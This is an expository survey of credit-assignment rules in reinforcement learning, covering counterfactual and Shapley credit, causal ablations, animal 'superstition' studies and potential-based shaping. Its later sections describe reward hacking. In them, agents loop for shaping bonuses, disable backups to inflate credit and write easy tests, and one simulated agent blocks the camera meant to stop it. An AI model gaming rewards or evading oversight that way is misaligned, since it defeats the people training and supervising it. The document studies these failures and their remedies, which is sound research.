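In an example from Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a beginner plays football badly in a team of strangers, and one of them turns out to be excellent and wins the match. Ordinary training would reinforce the beginner's mistakes. Subtracting the expected result doesn't help much, because before the match nobody knew how good the stranger was. Mesnard and colleagues' rule, *counterfactual credit assignment* (CCA), adds what became known later:

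CCA credit = return − V(s, Φ)

Φ is a summary of the rest of the episode, such as how well the stranger played, and V(s, Φ) is the expected return given the state and that summary. Given the state, Φ must carry no information about the action. Otherwise the baseline includes the action's own effect as if it were luck, and the agent learns nothing.

What CCA measures depends on how much Φ captures. If Φ captures nothing, the rule is the ordinary one-episode estimate of the advantage. Suppose instead that Φ captures every chance event in the episode, including the agent's own later choices, which Mesnard and colleagues count as chance when they credit an earlier action. V(s, Φ) is then the average result of the agent's possible actions in that same episode, so a step gets credit only if some alternative would have changed the result. This amounts to a but-for test weighted by how often the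 agent would have chosen each alternative.

*Leave-one-out* rules replace one action and keep the others. They are common in work on teams of agents, where the problem is to find out what each member contributed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe an older version, the difference reward:

difference reward = team's reward − team's reward if this agent had taken a default action

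The second term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so any action that improves the agent's difference reward also improves the team's reward. However, the rule needs an extra simulation for each agent, and the default action can be hard to choose. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, removes both requirements. It trains a network to estimate the value Q of everyone's actions together, and averages over the actions that the agent might have taken:

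COMA credit = Q(all actions) − Σ π(a′) · Q(all actions, with this agent's replaced by a′)

According to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), this baseline measures an agent's contribution accurately if the agent has tried each action often enough in the same state. This is realistic in a game with a few possible moves, but much less realistic for a language model's possible replies.

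One can apply the same idea to the steps of a single agent. The two kinds of ablation differ in what happens after the change:

- frozen ablation = outcome − outcome with the step replaced and the other recorded steps kept
- re-run ablation = outcome − average outcome with the step replaced and the agent carrying on afresh

The credit a step gets can depend on the default action it is compared with. Li and colleagues studied a small maze in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When the default was a random move, nearly every step got similar credit, because each one had to be right. They then scored the same run using a default navigator that heads for the goal and ignores walls. The moves after the door got about zero credit, because the navigator would have made them too, and the remaining steps shared the credit.

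The *Shapley value* comes from game theory. Start with every step replaced by its default, restore the real steps one at a time, and record how much each one changes the outcome. A step's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φₜ = average over orders of (outcome once step t is restored − outcome just before)

If Y = A or B, whichever step comes first brings success and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. If Y = A and B, whichever comes second brings success, so each again gets 1/2. The values always add up to the difference between the real outcome and the all-default outcome. Leave-one-out values don't always do this, since they are 0 and 0 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second. However, this method takes more computation, because T steps have 2ᵀ subsets to try.

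Finally, a training scheme could use degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the step.

### The five cases in numbers

Some of these rules need probabilities, so the table below assumes that each free choice is a fair coin toss. In the redundant and joint cases, the agent first decides whether to do A, then independently decides whether to do B. In the preemption case, it always applies the second fix if it skips the first. The formatting check comes after the fix. The library is broken half the time, and the agent cannot tell when. The default is to leave the step out. Only the agent's own actions share the Shapley credit, and uniform credit uses the agent's overall success rate as the group average. All the episodes in the table are successes.

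| Rule | Redundant (A, B) | Preemption (A) | Coincidental (C) | Joint (A, B) | Needless precaution (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Advantage | 1/4, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Hindsight credit (return) | 1/4, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 |
| COCOA (reward) | 1/3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1/3 |
| CCA, all chance events known | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
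| Leave-one-out, frozen ablation | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| COMA | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Re-run ablation | 1/2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Shapley, other steps frozen | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 or 1/2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2 |

In the advantage row, each action's credit is the change it makes in the agent's chance of success. In the redundant case, that chance is 3/4 before the agent chooses A and 1 afterwards, so A gets 1/4 and B gets 0. In the joint case, the chance rises from 1/4 to 1/2 with A and from 1/2 to 1 with B, so A gets 1/4 and B gets 1/2. The first redundant fix gets 1/2 in the re-run row because, without it, the agent still applies the other fix half the time.

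Only uniform credit rewards the coincidental check. Uniform credit gives the preemptive fix nothing because the backup always works, so every attempt succeeds and none is better than average. The rules that compare chances of success also give this fix nothing, but because success was already certain before the agent applied it. In the redundant case, these rules give all the credit to whichever fix came first.

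The advantage of 1/4 for the needless reinstallation is defensible because the agent did not know whether the library was broken, and reinstalling it raised the chance of success from 3/4 to 1. The rules that give zero use a fact the agent did not have. Although 1/4 is wrong as a description of what repaired the program, it is the right advice for the next time the agent is equally uncertain.

Only the Shapley row with frozen steps matches ordinary judgment in all five cases. Its last zero depends on what counts as a contributor. If a working library also counts as one, with a broken library as its default, the reinstallation gets 1/2. The row's results also depend on freezing, which does well in these five cases but fails in others.

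### Two ablations that fail in opposite ways

Freezing the later steps blocks any cause that works through them. Suppose the coding agent reads a file (X), which leads it to edit the right line (E), which makes the tests pass:

E = X
Y = E

If the reading is deleted but the edit is kept, the tests still pass, so frozen ablation gives the reading no credit. But the agent needed the reading to find the line. Re-run ablation correctly credits the reading, because without it the agent edits the wrong line and the tests fail.

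When a backup is ready, the results reverse, with re-run ablation giving the first fix no credit and frozen ablation giving it full credit.

Both problems can occur in one episode. Suppose that reading the file leads to the first fix, and that the backup is to restore an older version of the program, which requires no reading:

A = X
B = not A
Y = A or B

Deleting the reading while freezing everything else leaves the first fix in place, so the tests pass. Re-running the agent without the reading leads it to restore the older version, so the tests pass again. Neither ablation gives the reading any credit. To reveal its role, an ablation must let the first fix disappear while preventing the agent from restoring the older version.

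| Step | Frozen ablation | Re-run ablation | Halpern–Pearl definition (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fix, with a backup ready | 1 | 0 | Cause |
| Reading that led to the right edit | 0 | 1 | Cause |
| Reading that led to the first fix, with a backup ready | 0 | 0 | Cause |

The Halpern–Pearl definition succeeds in all three rows because it searches over what to hold fixed and accepts any choice that reveals a dependence. But this means it can count too many things as causes. For example, it counted the bodyguard's choice of drink as a cause of death, although the assassin would have poisoned the other drink instead. It also treats flukes like reliable causes. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, someone drops a lit match far from a petrol station. The match sets a passing squirrel's tail alight, and the squirrel runs to the station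 and starts a fire. The definition treats this the same as dropping the match beside the pump. The paper's averaged score can give less weight to such unlikely circumstances.

The averaging also makes the score usable on larger problems. In the paper's tests, an exact search for causes exceeded its one-hour limit at 17 variables, while the sampled score was still right 85% of the time at 89 variables. That is enough variables for many agent episodes, if there is a causal model of the episode to sample from.

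### A first step that a retry could replace

Real agents rarely have a backup that always works. Suppose an agent takes the right first step half the time and then always succeeds. When it takes the wrong one, it recovers 90% of the time. Its chance of success before the first step is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the right step's advantage is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the agent cannot recover, its chance of success beforehand is 0.5, and the same step's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

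| Credit for the right first step | Recovers 90% of the time | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Hindsight credit | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| COCOA contribution | 0.053 | 1 |
| Re-run ablation | 0.1 | 1 |
| Frozen ablation | 1 | 1 |

As a guide to improvement, 0.05 is exactly right because it equals the gain in success rate from taking the right step every time instead of half the time. If the agent takes that step with probability p, its success rate is 0.9 + 0.1p, which rises from 95% to 100% as p goes from 0.5 to 1. A rule that gave the step 0.5 would make it seem as important as a step that decides half of all attempts, and training would focus on a choice that hardly affects the results. The advantage also gives sensible credit when the agent recovers from a wrong step. If the agent always succeeds once it tries to recover, but tries only 90% of the time, then in an episode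 that needed a recovery the wrong step gets −0.05 and the decision to recover gets +0.1.

A credit of 0.05 is misleading as an account of what caused a particular success. Whenever the agent took the right step, the recovery never ran, so the step led to success just as it would have for an agent that could not recover. Yet its credit is ten times smaller because the agent could have recovered from a wrong step. If the agent's recovery rate rises to 99%, the credit drops to 0.005, although nothing about those successes has changed. A developer who took a low advantage to mean that the step did little, and removed it, would make the agent depend on recovering every time.

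Degree of responsibility can have the same problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate it for the assassin with two chances to poison a victim's water. If the assassin planned to poison the water only at the first chance, the degree of responsibility for the death is 1. If the plan was to try again whenever the water was still clean, it is 1/2, even though the assassin's actions and the victim's death are the same. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent should not be able to lower its responsibility by planning more bad actions. They propose a family of measures that don't count the agent's own actions among the other changes needed, and these give 1 under both plans. In their simulated card game, they corrected for two flaws they had found in earlier definitions of cause. The largest resulting change in the agents' total responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on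 the measure.

### Four requirements for causal credit

Li and colleagues try to state what any causal credit rule should do. They set out four requirements:

1. **Causal admissibility.** A step that is not a cause gets zero credit.
2. **Causal power.** A step that is a cause gets some credit, positive or negative.
3. **Causal normality.** Of two steps with equal effects, the one that gets more credit is the one whose worse alternatives were more likely under the default behaviour.
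4. **Causal effect scaling.** Given the same default behaviour, a step with a larger effect gets more credit.

Their own rule, the *counterfactual Shapley value*, combines both kinds of ablation. It picks a set of steps and replaces them with actions drawn from a default policy. Every other step keeps its recorded action as long as the agent is in the recorded state. Once the state differs, the agent chooses again. The value of the set is the real outcome minus the simulated one, and the Shapley formula divides the total among the steps. This rule gives credit to the reading that led to the right edit. With "do nothing" as the default, the reading and the edit get 1/2 each.

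Li and colleagues present a theorem that these values meet all four requirements. They also compare 14 other entries, including the advantage-based, hindsight, COCOA and CCA rules, and find that none meets all four. The significance of these results depends on their definition of a cause, which they give in an appendix and call *functional dependence*. A step counts as a cause if changing it would change the outcome under some setting of the other actions, whether or not those actions happened.

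The second requirement is broad enough to cover an unused backup. Suppose the agent drafts a second fix, applies the first, and has a script that applies the second if the tests fail. The tests pass, so the script does nothing. The draft is still functionally a cause, so it must get credit under the second requirement, although no Halpern–Pearl version counts it as a cause. Li and colleagues say functional dependence is necessary for causation under the major definitions, which is plausible, but their second requirement treats it as sufficient.

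The values depend on the default. Suppose the agent would have applied the first fix with or without the draft. With a default of doing nothing, the agent still succeeds if either the draft or the first fix is removed, but fails if both are. Each gets 1/2, so the rule does not distinguish the fix that repaired the program from the one that stayed in a file. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* finds a similar result for SHAP, a popular Shapley-based method for explaining predictions. In the example of the bank that rejected a woman without looking at her credit score, SHAP tends to divide responsibility about evenly between her sex and her credit.

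In training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the default. If that policy always drafts the second fix, every simulated run succeeds and both steps get zero credit, even though the first fix is a cause under functional dependence and under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Li and colleagues require only that a setting exist in which the step matters, so the first fix meets their stated requirement, although the only such setting, with both fixes missing, never arises under this policy.

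The proof also has a gap that has nothing to do with backups. It argues that a cause must change the outcome in at least one combination, and that this change has positive weight in the Shapley average, so the average cannot be zero. But positive and negative changes can cancel. Suppose a program works only if two settings match. By default both are 1, and the agent changes both to 2, choosing the second without looking at the first. Changing either setting back would break the program, so both steps pass the but-for test. Now compute the Shapley value:

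- If the agent's change to a setting is restored first, the settings no longer match and success turns into failure: −1.
- If it is restored second, they match again and failure turns into success: +1.

The average is zero for both steps, so the theorem's second part is false as stated, although such exact cancellation may be rare. The zeros make some sense, because the program would also have worked if the agent had left both settings alone. They conflict with the rule that every cause gets credit, but they agree with the Shapley property that credits add up to the total improvement, which is zero here.

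### What logs cannot reveal

All these rules except uniform credit rely on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Zhang works out when data can supply one. The target is a comparison between the real action and a stated reference action, with a stated procedure for everything that follows:

contrast = E[ R after the real action − R after the reference action ]

Zhang proves that if an experimenter exactly restores the state from which both actions start, runs each action from it, and continues both branches in the same declared way, the average difference between the branches is an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Using the same random numbers in both branches can change how noisy the estimate is, but not what it estimates. A different reference action or way of continuing defines a different quantity, such as frozen or re-run ablation.

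Restoring an earlier state exactly is difficult because feeding a transcript back into a language model doesn't recreate the model's exact internal state or restore the files, web pages or databases the agent was using. In the needless reinstallation case, re-running from the transcript alone could start on a machine with a broken library. If the library is broken on half the machines, the reinstallation gets a credit of 1/2 instead of 0. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much they differ by chance.

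Even perfect restoration yields only an average, which cannot always show what would have happened in a single run. Suppose a reward depends on a coin toss after the agent's last action, and the action does not affect the odds. If the toss wins, the action deserves no credit if the toss would have landed the same way whatever the agent did, but it may deserve some if a different action would have led to a new toss.

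Li and colleagues settle such questions by assuming that chance events are drawn anew when the simulated state or action differs from the recorded one. Replacing the last action therefore produces a new toss, so the action gets a credit of +1/2 after a win and −1/2 after a loss, which averages to zero. In the task they used for training, the lucky reward arrives near the start, so the simulation keeps it and the last action gets zero credit in every episode. Triantafyllou and colleagues make a different assumption in their simulations, which rules out one kind of odd counterfactual.

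Logs alone may not be enough to estimate even the average effect. Zhang lists two further conditions for using them: both actions must have occurred in the same kind of state, and no unlogged factor can have influenced both the choice and the result. The coincidental formatting check can violate the second condition. Suppose the agent forms a good plan half the time. When it does, it runs the check and then applies the right fix; otherwise it does neither. The success rate is then 100% after the check and 50% overall. If the log doesn't record the plan, the check's estimated advantage is 0.5, although its real effect is zero.

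Zhang also proves that logs can leave the sign of a step's credit undetermined. The proof uses a hidden fact that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, an action that always matches it, and a reward that is always 1. For a coding agent, the hidden fact could be the type of machine. The agent applies fix 0 on type 0 and fix 1 on type 1, every episode succeeds, and the log never mentions the machine. The same log could come from either of two worlds:

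| | Fix 0 works on | Fix 1 works on | Average effect of choosing fix 1 over fix 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | Type 0 only | Both types | +1/2 |
| Second world | Both types | Type 1 only | −1/2 |

In the first world, fix 1 makes no difference on type 0 and makes the program work on type 1. In the second, it breaks the program on type 0 and makes no difference on type 1. No calculation on the log can distinguish the two worlds, however many episodes it contains, because the agent never tried the other fix on either type of machine. If these are the only two possibilities, trying fix 1 once on a type 0 machine would show which is true.

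## When wrong credit changes what an agent learns to do

How much harm a wrong credit does depends on how training uses it. Suppose a scoring model gives +0.1 to every formatting check, although the checks do nothing to improve the outcome. The designers can use that number as an estimate that replaces the advantage in the policy gradient, in which case the goal is still to pass the tests. Or they can add it to the reward, so that it becomes part of the total that training maximises.

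If cₜ is the credit of step t, the updates are:

credit as an estimate: Σₜ cₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

credit paid as reward: Σₜ (cₜ + cₜ₊₁ + … + c_T) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

When the 0.1 is used as an estimate, it changes only how likely the agent is to run the check. If the designers add it to the agent's reward, it also counts towards every earlier step. Training then favours anything that leads to more checks, such as opening extra files or delaying the final fix, and the agent can learn to create situations in which the rule gives it more reward.

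### When errors in an estimate cancel

Consider a state in which the agent runs the check with probability p and otherwise skips it. If a single parameter θ controls that probability through the usual formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), then ∇ log π is 1 − p for running the check and −p for skipping it. Suppose both choices get the same mistaken credit m. The average push from the mistake is:

p · m · (1 − p) + (1 − p) · m · (−p) = 0

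Subtracting a baseline does no harm because it shifts the credit for every action equally. If the agent runs the check with probability p, and only running the check gets mistaken credit m, the average push toward running it is p(1 − p)m per update. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.1, that is 0.025, and collecting more episodes does not shrink it.

Errors in credit cancel only if their average is the same for every action the agent might take in a given state. Luck in the rest of the episode meets this condition, but a scoring model that overrates formatting checks does not. Frozen ablation also fails to meet it, because it gives zero credit to the reading that led to the right edit. An agent that learned only from frozen ablations would get no reinforcement for reading files.

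Even when errors in credit average to zero, a single training run can teach an agent a useless habit. If a few lucky episodes make a check more likely, only later chance errors or a penalty for running the check will make it less likely again. The probability p of running the check drifts randomly, and more slowly near 0 or 1, because the typical update shrinks with p(1 − p). A run can therefore end with an agent that almost always performs a check that never helped. A small penalty for each command would push that probability back down.

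Li and colleagues argue that their counterfactual Shapley values are safe to use as estimates. Their *gradient equivalence* lemma states that multiplying each step's push by that step's own credit gives, on average, the same update as multiplying every push by the whole return. The proof has three stages:

1. The credits in an episode add up to Y − Y¹. Here Y is the actual return, and Y¹ is the return of a simulated run in which the default policy chooses every action.
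2. The simulated run draws its actions afresh, so Y¹ carries no information about which action the agent really took in a given state.
3. Y¹ therefore behaves like a baseline, and its average effect on the update is zero.

This shows only that the total credit can replace the return. The lemma states that each step can use its own share, and the joint case is a counterexample. Suppose success requires both A and B, and the agent decides on each by a fair coin toss. Once it has done A, the advantage is +1/2 for doing B and −1/2 for skipping it. With the agent's own policy as the default, the corresponding Shapley credits average +3/8 and −3/8. They are smaller because half of the orders replace A with the default before B, and B matters less when A may be missing. The average push towards A is correct, but the push towards B is only three quarters of the correct size.

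Both pushes still have the right sign, so this error would slow learning but not reverse it. The equivalence is exact if every step uses the episode's total credit, but then how the rule divided the total makes no difference.

### Accidental reward in animals

Psychologists have studied whether accidental reward produces rituals since 1948, when B. F. Skinner published an experiment on "superstition" in pigeons. Skinner put each hungry pigeon in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals, whatever the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed behaviour so distinct that two observers could agree on how often it happened. One turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that food strengthened whatever the bird was doing when the food arrived, which made the bird more likely to be doing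 the same thing at the next delivery, and that this strengthened the behaviour further.

The policy gradient can produce a similar loop if it uses no baseline, because every reward strengthens the actions that came before it. A good baseline removes the loop. If food always comes on schedule, the agent expects it, so the return minus the expected return is zero after every action. This suggests that accidental rituals should be more common when success is hard to predict.

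In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag challenged Skinner's explanation. They repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did at each moment between feedings. Shortly before food was due, nearly all the birds pecked. Earlier in the interval they did other things, such as turning or walking along a wall. The pattern was similar when the birds had to peck to get food. In early sessions, the birds often had their heads in the feeder opening when food arrived, but pecking later replaced this behaviour. If accidental reward had shaped what the birds did, they should have kept putting their heads in the opening. The results suggest that pigeons tend to peck when they expect food, whether or not food has happened to arrive just after a peck.

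Language models also pick up habits from human text before reinforcement learning. If a trained model performs a useless step, that is therefore weak evidence that reward created it. Better evidence would be that the step became more common during training with that reward but not with a different one.

Other experiments removed the link between an action and its reward, which psychologists call degrading the contingency. Lynn Hammond (1980) trained rats to press a lever for water, and then also gave them water when they did not press, with the same probability. Each press was still as likely as before to bring water, but the rats pressed much less. The usual measure of contingency is:

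ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

If the rat presses with probability p, the advantage of pressing is (1 − p) · ΔP, so when free water reduces ΔP to zero, the advantage also falls to zero. A rule based only on how often reward followed a press would have given pressing the same credit as before the free water. Zero advantage alone would not make a rat stop pressing, so the effort probably contributed.

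Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson (1998) ruled out a simpler explanation, that free rewards make animals less interested in working. Their rats could take two actions, each earning a different food. When the experimenters gave them one of the foods for free, the rats mainly cut back on the action that earned it.

These studies show that animals can respond to whether an action affects the outcome, and that accidental timing is a weaker source of rituals than Skinner thought.

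### Repetition and loops

Deliberate rewards produce useless behaviour more reliably than accidental ones. The simplest scheme rewards whatever tends to accompany success. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot soccer player whose designers add a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. If a goal is worth 1 and a touch 0.1, eleven touches earn more than a goal.

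Rewarding touches only in matches the robot wins would give it a reason to score, but it would still earn more reward for every extra touch that didn't endanger the win. Similarly, a coding agent that earns 0.1 for each formatting check in a successful episode has a reason to repeat the check as long as the episode still succeeds. Language models rewarded for each reasoning step can also learn to repeat themselves.

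An agent can also exploit such a reward without repeating an action. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that had to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block is on top of another. The agent flipped the red block over, which also raised its bottom face and was much easier than stacking.

Rewarding progress avoids rewarding steps that change nothing. But unless the scheme also penalizes lost progress, the agent can earn reward by undoing its work and doing it again. Suppose the coding agent has a 90% chance of success. If it deletes its fix, the chance falls to 40%, and restoring the fix earns 0.5. Repeating this three times earns 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for passing the tests.

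Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Klassen also gives a simplified version in which every move subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designers add a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then adds 2 points in total, and a move back subtracts 1. The agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, so with enough time it can collect more than 100 without reaching the goal.

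### Payments that cancel

If the designers also charge 3 for each move in the wrong direction, going forward and back costs the agent 2, exactly as it would with no bonuses. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general method called *potential-based shaping*. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay for changes in it:

extra reward for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

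Here γ is the discount on later rewards. If there is none, three steps pay:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel. With a discount, the extra reward at time t counts for γᵗ, and the sum over T steps is:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero once an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change where it started. The extra reward therefore shifts every policy's expected return from that start by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

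If the potential is the chance of success, a coding agent that starts at 40% earns 0.2 for reading the right file, which raises its chance to 60%. When the tests pass, it earns the outcome reward of 1 minus the current potential of 0.6, or 0.4. Its total reward is 0.6, the outcome reward minus the starting potential. If it deletes a fix and then restores it along the way, it loses 0.5 and then gains 0.5, so its total stays the same.

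Klassen adds that the method preserves the ranking of near-optimal policies, and that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. According to Parr, any extra reward that does not cancel out will change the best policy in some environment. Other changes may still be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the changes that preserve the best policies in each task.

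Potential-based rewards are a way of giving an agent initial estimates of value. Wiewiora proves this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for several algorithms that learn the value of each action. An agent that receives the potential-based reward makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. A bad potential can therefore slow learning and waste exploration, as Parr points out, but it doesn't change what the agent should eventually learn.

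The guarantee depends on details that designers can easily get wrong. If the final potential is not zero, the agent earns reward by ending the episode wherever the scoring model gives the highest score, even if the program is still broken. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping reward. If training still discounts later rewards, the shaping rewards no longer cancel completely, leaving (1 − γ)Φ for each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 that waits in a state with a potential of 0.9 therefore earns about 0.009 per step.

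The practical benefit of potential-based rewards also varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with them than with ordinary rewards, although learning was less sensitive to the size of the rewards. A method called Delta applies the same kind of subtraction to step scores for language models.

The Shapley credits of Li and colleagues cancel in a similar way. Besides using them as estimates, Li and colleagues treat them as rewards, and a theorem states that the policy with the highest expected total credit is also the policy with the highest expected return. The expected total credit is:

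J(agent's policy) − J(default policy)

If the default policy is fixed, the second term is a constant and the theorem holds. But during training, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the default. The difference is then J − J = 0 for every policy, so a policy that always fails has the same total credit as one that always succeeds. In the proof, they treat the second term as having no gradient because the simulated actions are independent of the observed ones, but changing the policy also changes the simulated actions.

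The theorem therefore needs a fixed default. Training can still work if the algorithm copies the current policy before each update and uses that copy as the default while calculating the update. The total credit then gives the right direction for each update, but it does not define a goal. The same is true of the advantage, because the average advantage of an agent's own actions is always zero.

Few other intermediate rewards are safe in this strong sense. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that if every policy is possible, including those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return.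 They suggest that learned rewards may work better as aids to learning than as goals.

The definition is strict, because a single bad change of policy makes a pair hackable, even though training might never find that change. But Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising hand-made substitutes for the true reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

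### Removing the backup

If the designers pay the difference that re-run ablation measures, the agent can earn more by making the alternative worse.

Suppose the coding agent's first fix always works, and a backup would succeed 90% of the time without it. Applying the first fix earns a credit of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the agent disables the backup first, the fix earns 1 − 0 = 1, because the agent would certainly fail without it. Re-run ablation doesn't penalise disabling the backup, because the tests pass with or without that step.

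The agent can even earn more reward by succeeding less often. Suppose it also gets the outcome reward, so that keeping the backup earns it 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If disabling the backup also damages the first fix, so that the fix works only 60% of the time, the agent expects 0.6 from the outcome and 0.6 from the difference. The total of 1.2 is more than 1.1, even though the agent now fails in 40% of episodes.

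*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, 2001) studies difference rewards for teams of agents. Its rewards avoid this problem if an agent's actions cannot affect the subtracted term. This is the case when each agent acts once and the comparison replaces that action.

Rewarding an agent by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome under default behaviour can fail when agents act over time. Suppose an agent persuades a teammate not to prepare a backup. If the comparison keeps the teammate's recorded actions, it will contain no backup, so the default outcome looks worse and the agent's reward rises. To meet Wolpert and Tumer's condition, the comparison would have to start before the persuasion and let the teammate respond to the agent's default behaviour.

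For a single coding agent, the comparison would have to replace every step, including the one that disabled the backup. The default episode then always has a working backup and a 90% chance of success, so the agent earns 0.1 whatever it does to the backup. Rewarding each step by the signed change in the chance of success also removes the incentive to disable the backup. Suppose the designers hold these chances fixed at those of an earlier policy, which applied the first fix half the time and otherwise relied on the backup. That policy succeeded in 95% of episodes with the backup and 50% without it.

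| What the designers pay for | Agent keeps the backup | Agent disables the backup first |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from leaving out the first fix | 0.1 | 1 |
| Signed changes in the chance of success | 0.05 | −0.45 + 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Difference from an episode of default actions | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent can learn from the signed changes which step caused the damage, because disabling the backup reduces its reward by 0.45. The comparison with a default episode gives only one number for the whole episode, so it is safe but no more informative than the outcome.

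Both safe ways of rewarding intermediate actions give a total equal to the outcome reward minus a constant. If a ritual, or useless step, leaves the outcome reward unchanged, it also leaves the total unchanged, so neither method discourages it. An agent that should avoid useless steps needs an outcome reward that penalizes them.

### Splitting steps and manufacturing causes

When Shapley values divide a reward among the steps of several agents, each agent can increase its share by splitting its own work into more steps. If one agent does A, another does B, and success requires both, each gets 1/2. If the first agent splits A into two necessary steps, the three steps get equal shares, so the first agent gets 2/3. With k steps it gets k/(k + 1), although it has done the same work. Duplicating a redundant step has the same effect. If A or B alone is enough and the first agent does A twice, the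 three steps share the credit equally, and the first agent again gets 2/3.

A single agent that collects all the shares of credit gains nothing by splitting one step into several, because the shares still add up to 1. Splitting becomes a problem if the designers reward several agents separately or reward only some kinds of step. For example, if they rewarded lines of reasoning but not commands, the agent could get more reward by spreading the same reasoning over more lines.

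Rewards based on actual causation have a different weakness. Degree of responsibility gives a credit of 1/2 for needlessly reinstalling any working library the program depends on. An agent that reinstalls ten of them therefore earns 5, while passing the tests earns 1.

If credit depends on what is normal, the agent no longer earns this reward where libraries usually work. But it can break a library and then repair it. The tests would have failed without the repair, so the repair passes the but-for test and earns a reward of 1 as a genuine cause of success. Unless the designers penalize the breakage, the agent can repeat this cycle for more reward, just as it can by deleting and restoring a fix.

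Responsibility also depends on what the agent would have done otherwise. An assassin with two chances to poison a victim's water has only half the responsibility if he planned to try again. With n chances, n decisions would have to change to save the victim, so the responsibility is 1/n.

If designers penalized an agent in proportion to its responsibility for a failure, an agent that would make the same harmful choice at each of ten opportunities would receive a tenth of the penalty. Under the measures that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, it would receive the full penalty.

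The same arithmetic discourages useful backups when designers reward successes. If nine backups would each act when needed, ten things would have to go differently for the agent to fail. The first fix then earns 1/10 instead of 1, so the agent earns more reward without the backups.

### Changing what training can reward

Some remedies stop training from rewarding certain kinds of influence at all. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022) propose one in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Designers mark some parts of the environment as "delicate", meaning the agent should not use them as a means to an end. Training then rewards only the effects of the agent's actions that do not pass through those parts.

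The coding agent's designers could mark the backup as delicate. They would calculate the reward by simulating the episode with the agent's real actions, but with the backup in the state it would have had under a default policy. The reward for the first fix would then stay at 0.1 even if the agent disabled the real backup.

The method needs a causal model that can separate the routes by which an action affects the outcome, and the designers have to know in advance which parts are delicate. It also removes the incentive to protect the backup, so the agent may still delete it while freeing disk space. The approach therefore works best for things that are unlikely to be harmed by accident.

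Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take another approach in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges each step when the agent takes it, according to how useful the step seems likely to be. The training signal for a step consists of that approval and any immediate reward, and nothing that happens later counts towards it:

Σₜ (immediate rewardₜ + approvalₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

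This has the same form as credit used as an estimate. An agent that disables a backup gets no credit for the larger reward this makes possible later, so training encourages disabling backups only if the overseer approves of it. Similarly, the agent has no reason to delete a fix to earn approval for restoring it.

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the later result could not reward the test-writing step, and the model did not learn this strategy. In another experiment, a simulated agent earned reward for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after the first one. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera so it could push in more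 boxes, but training with MONA did not.

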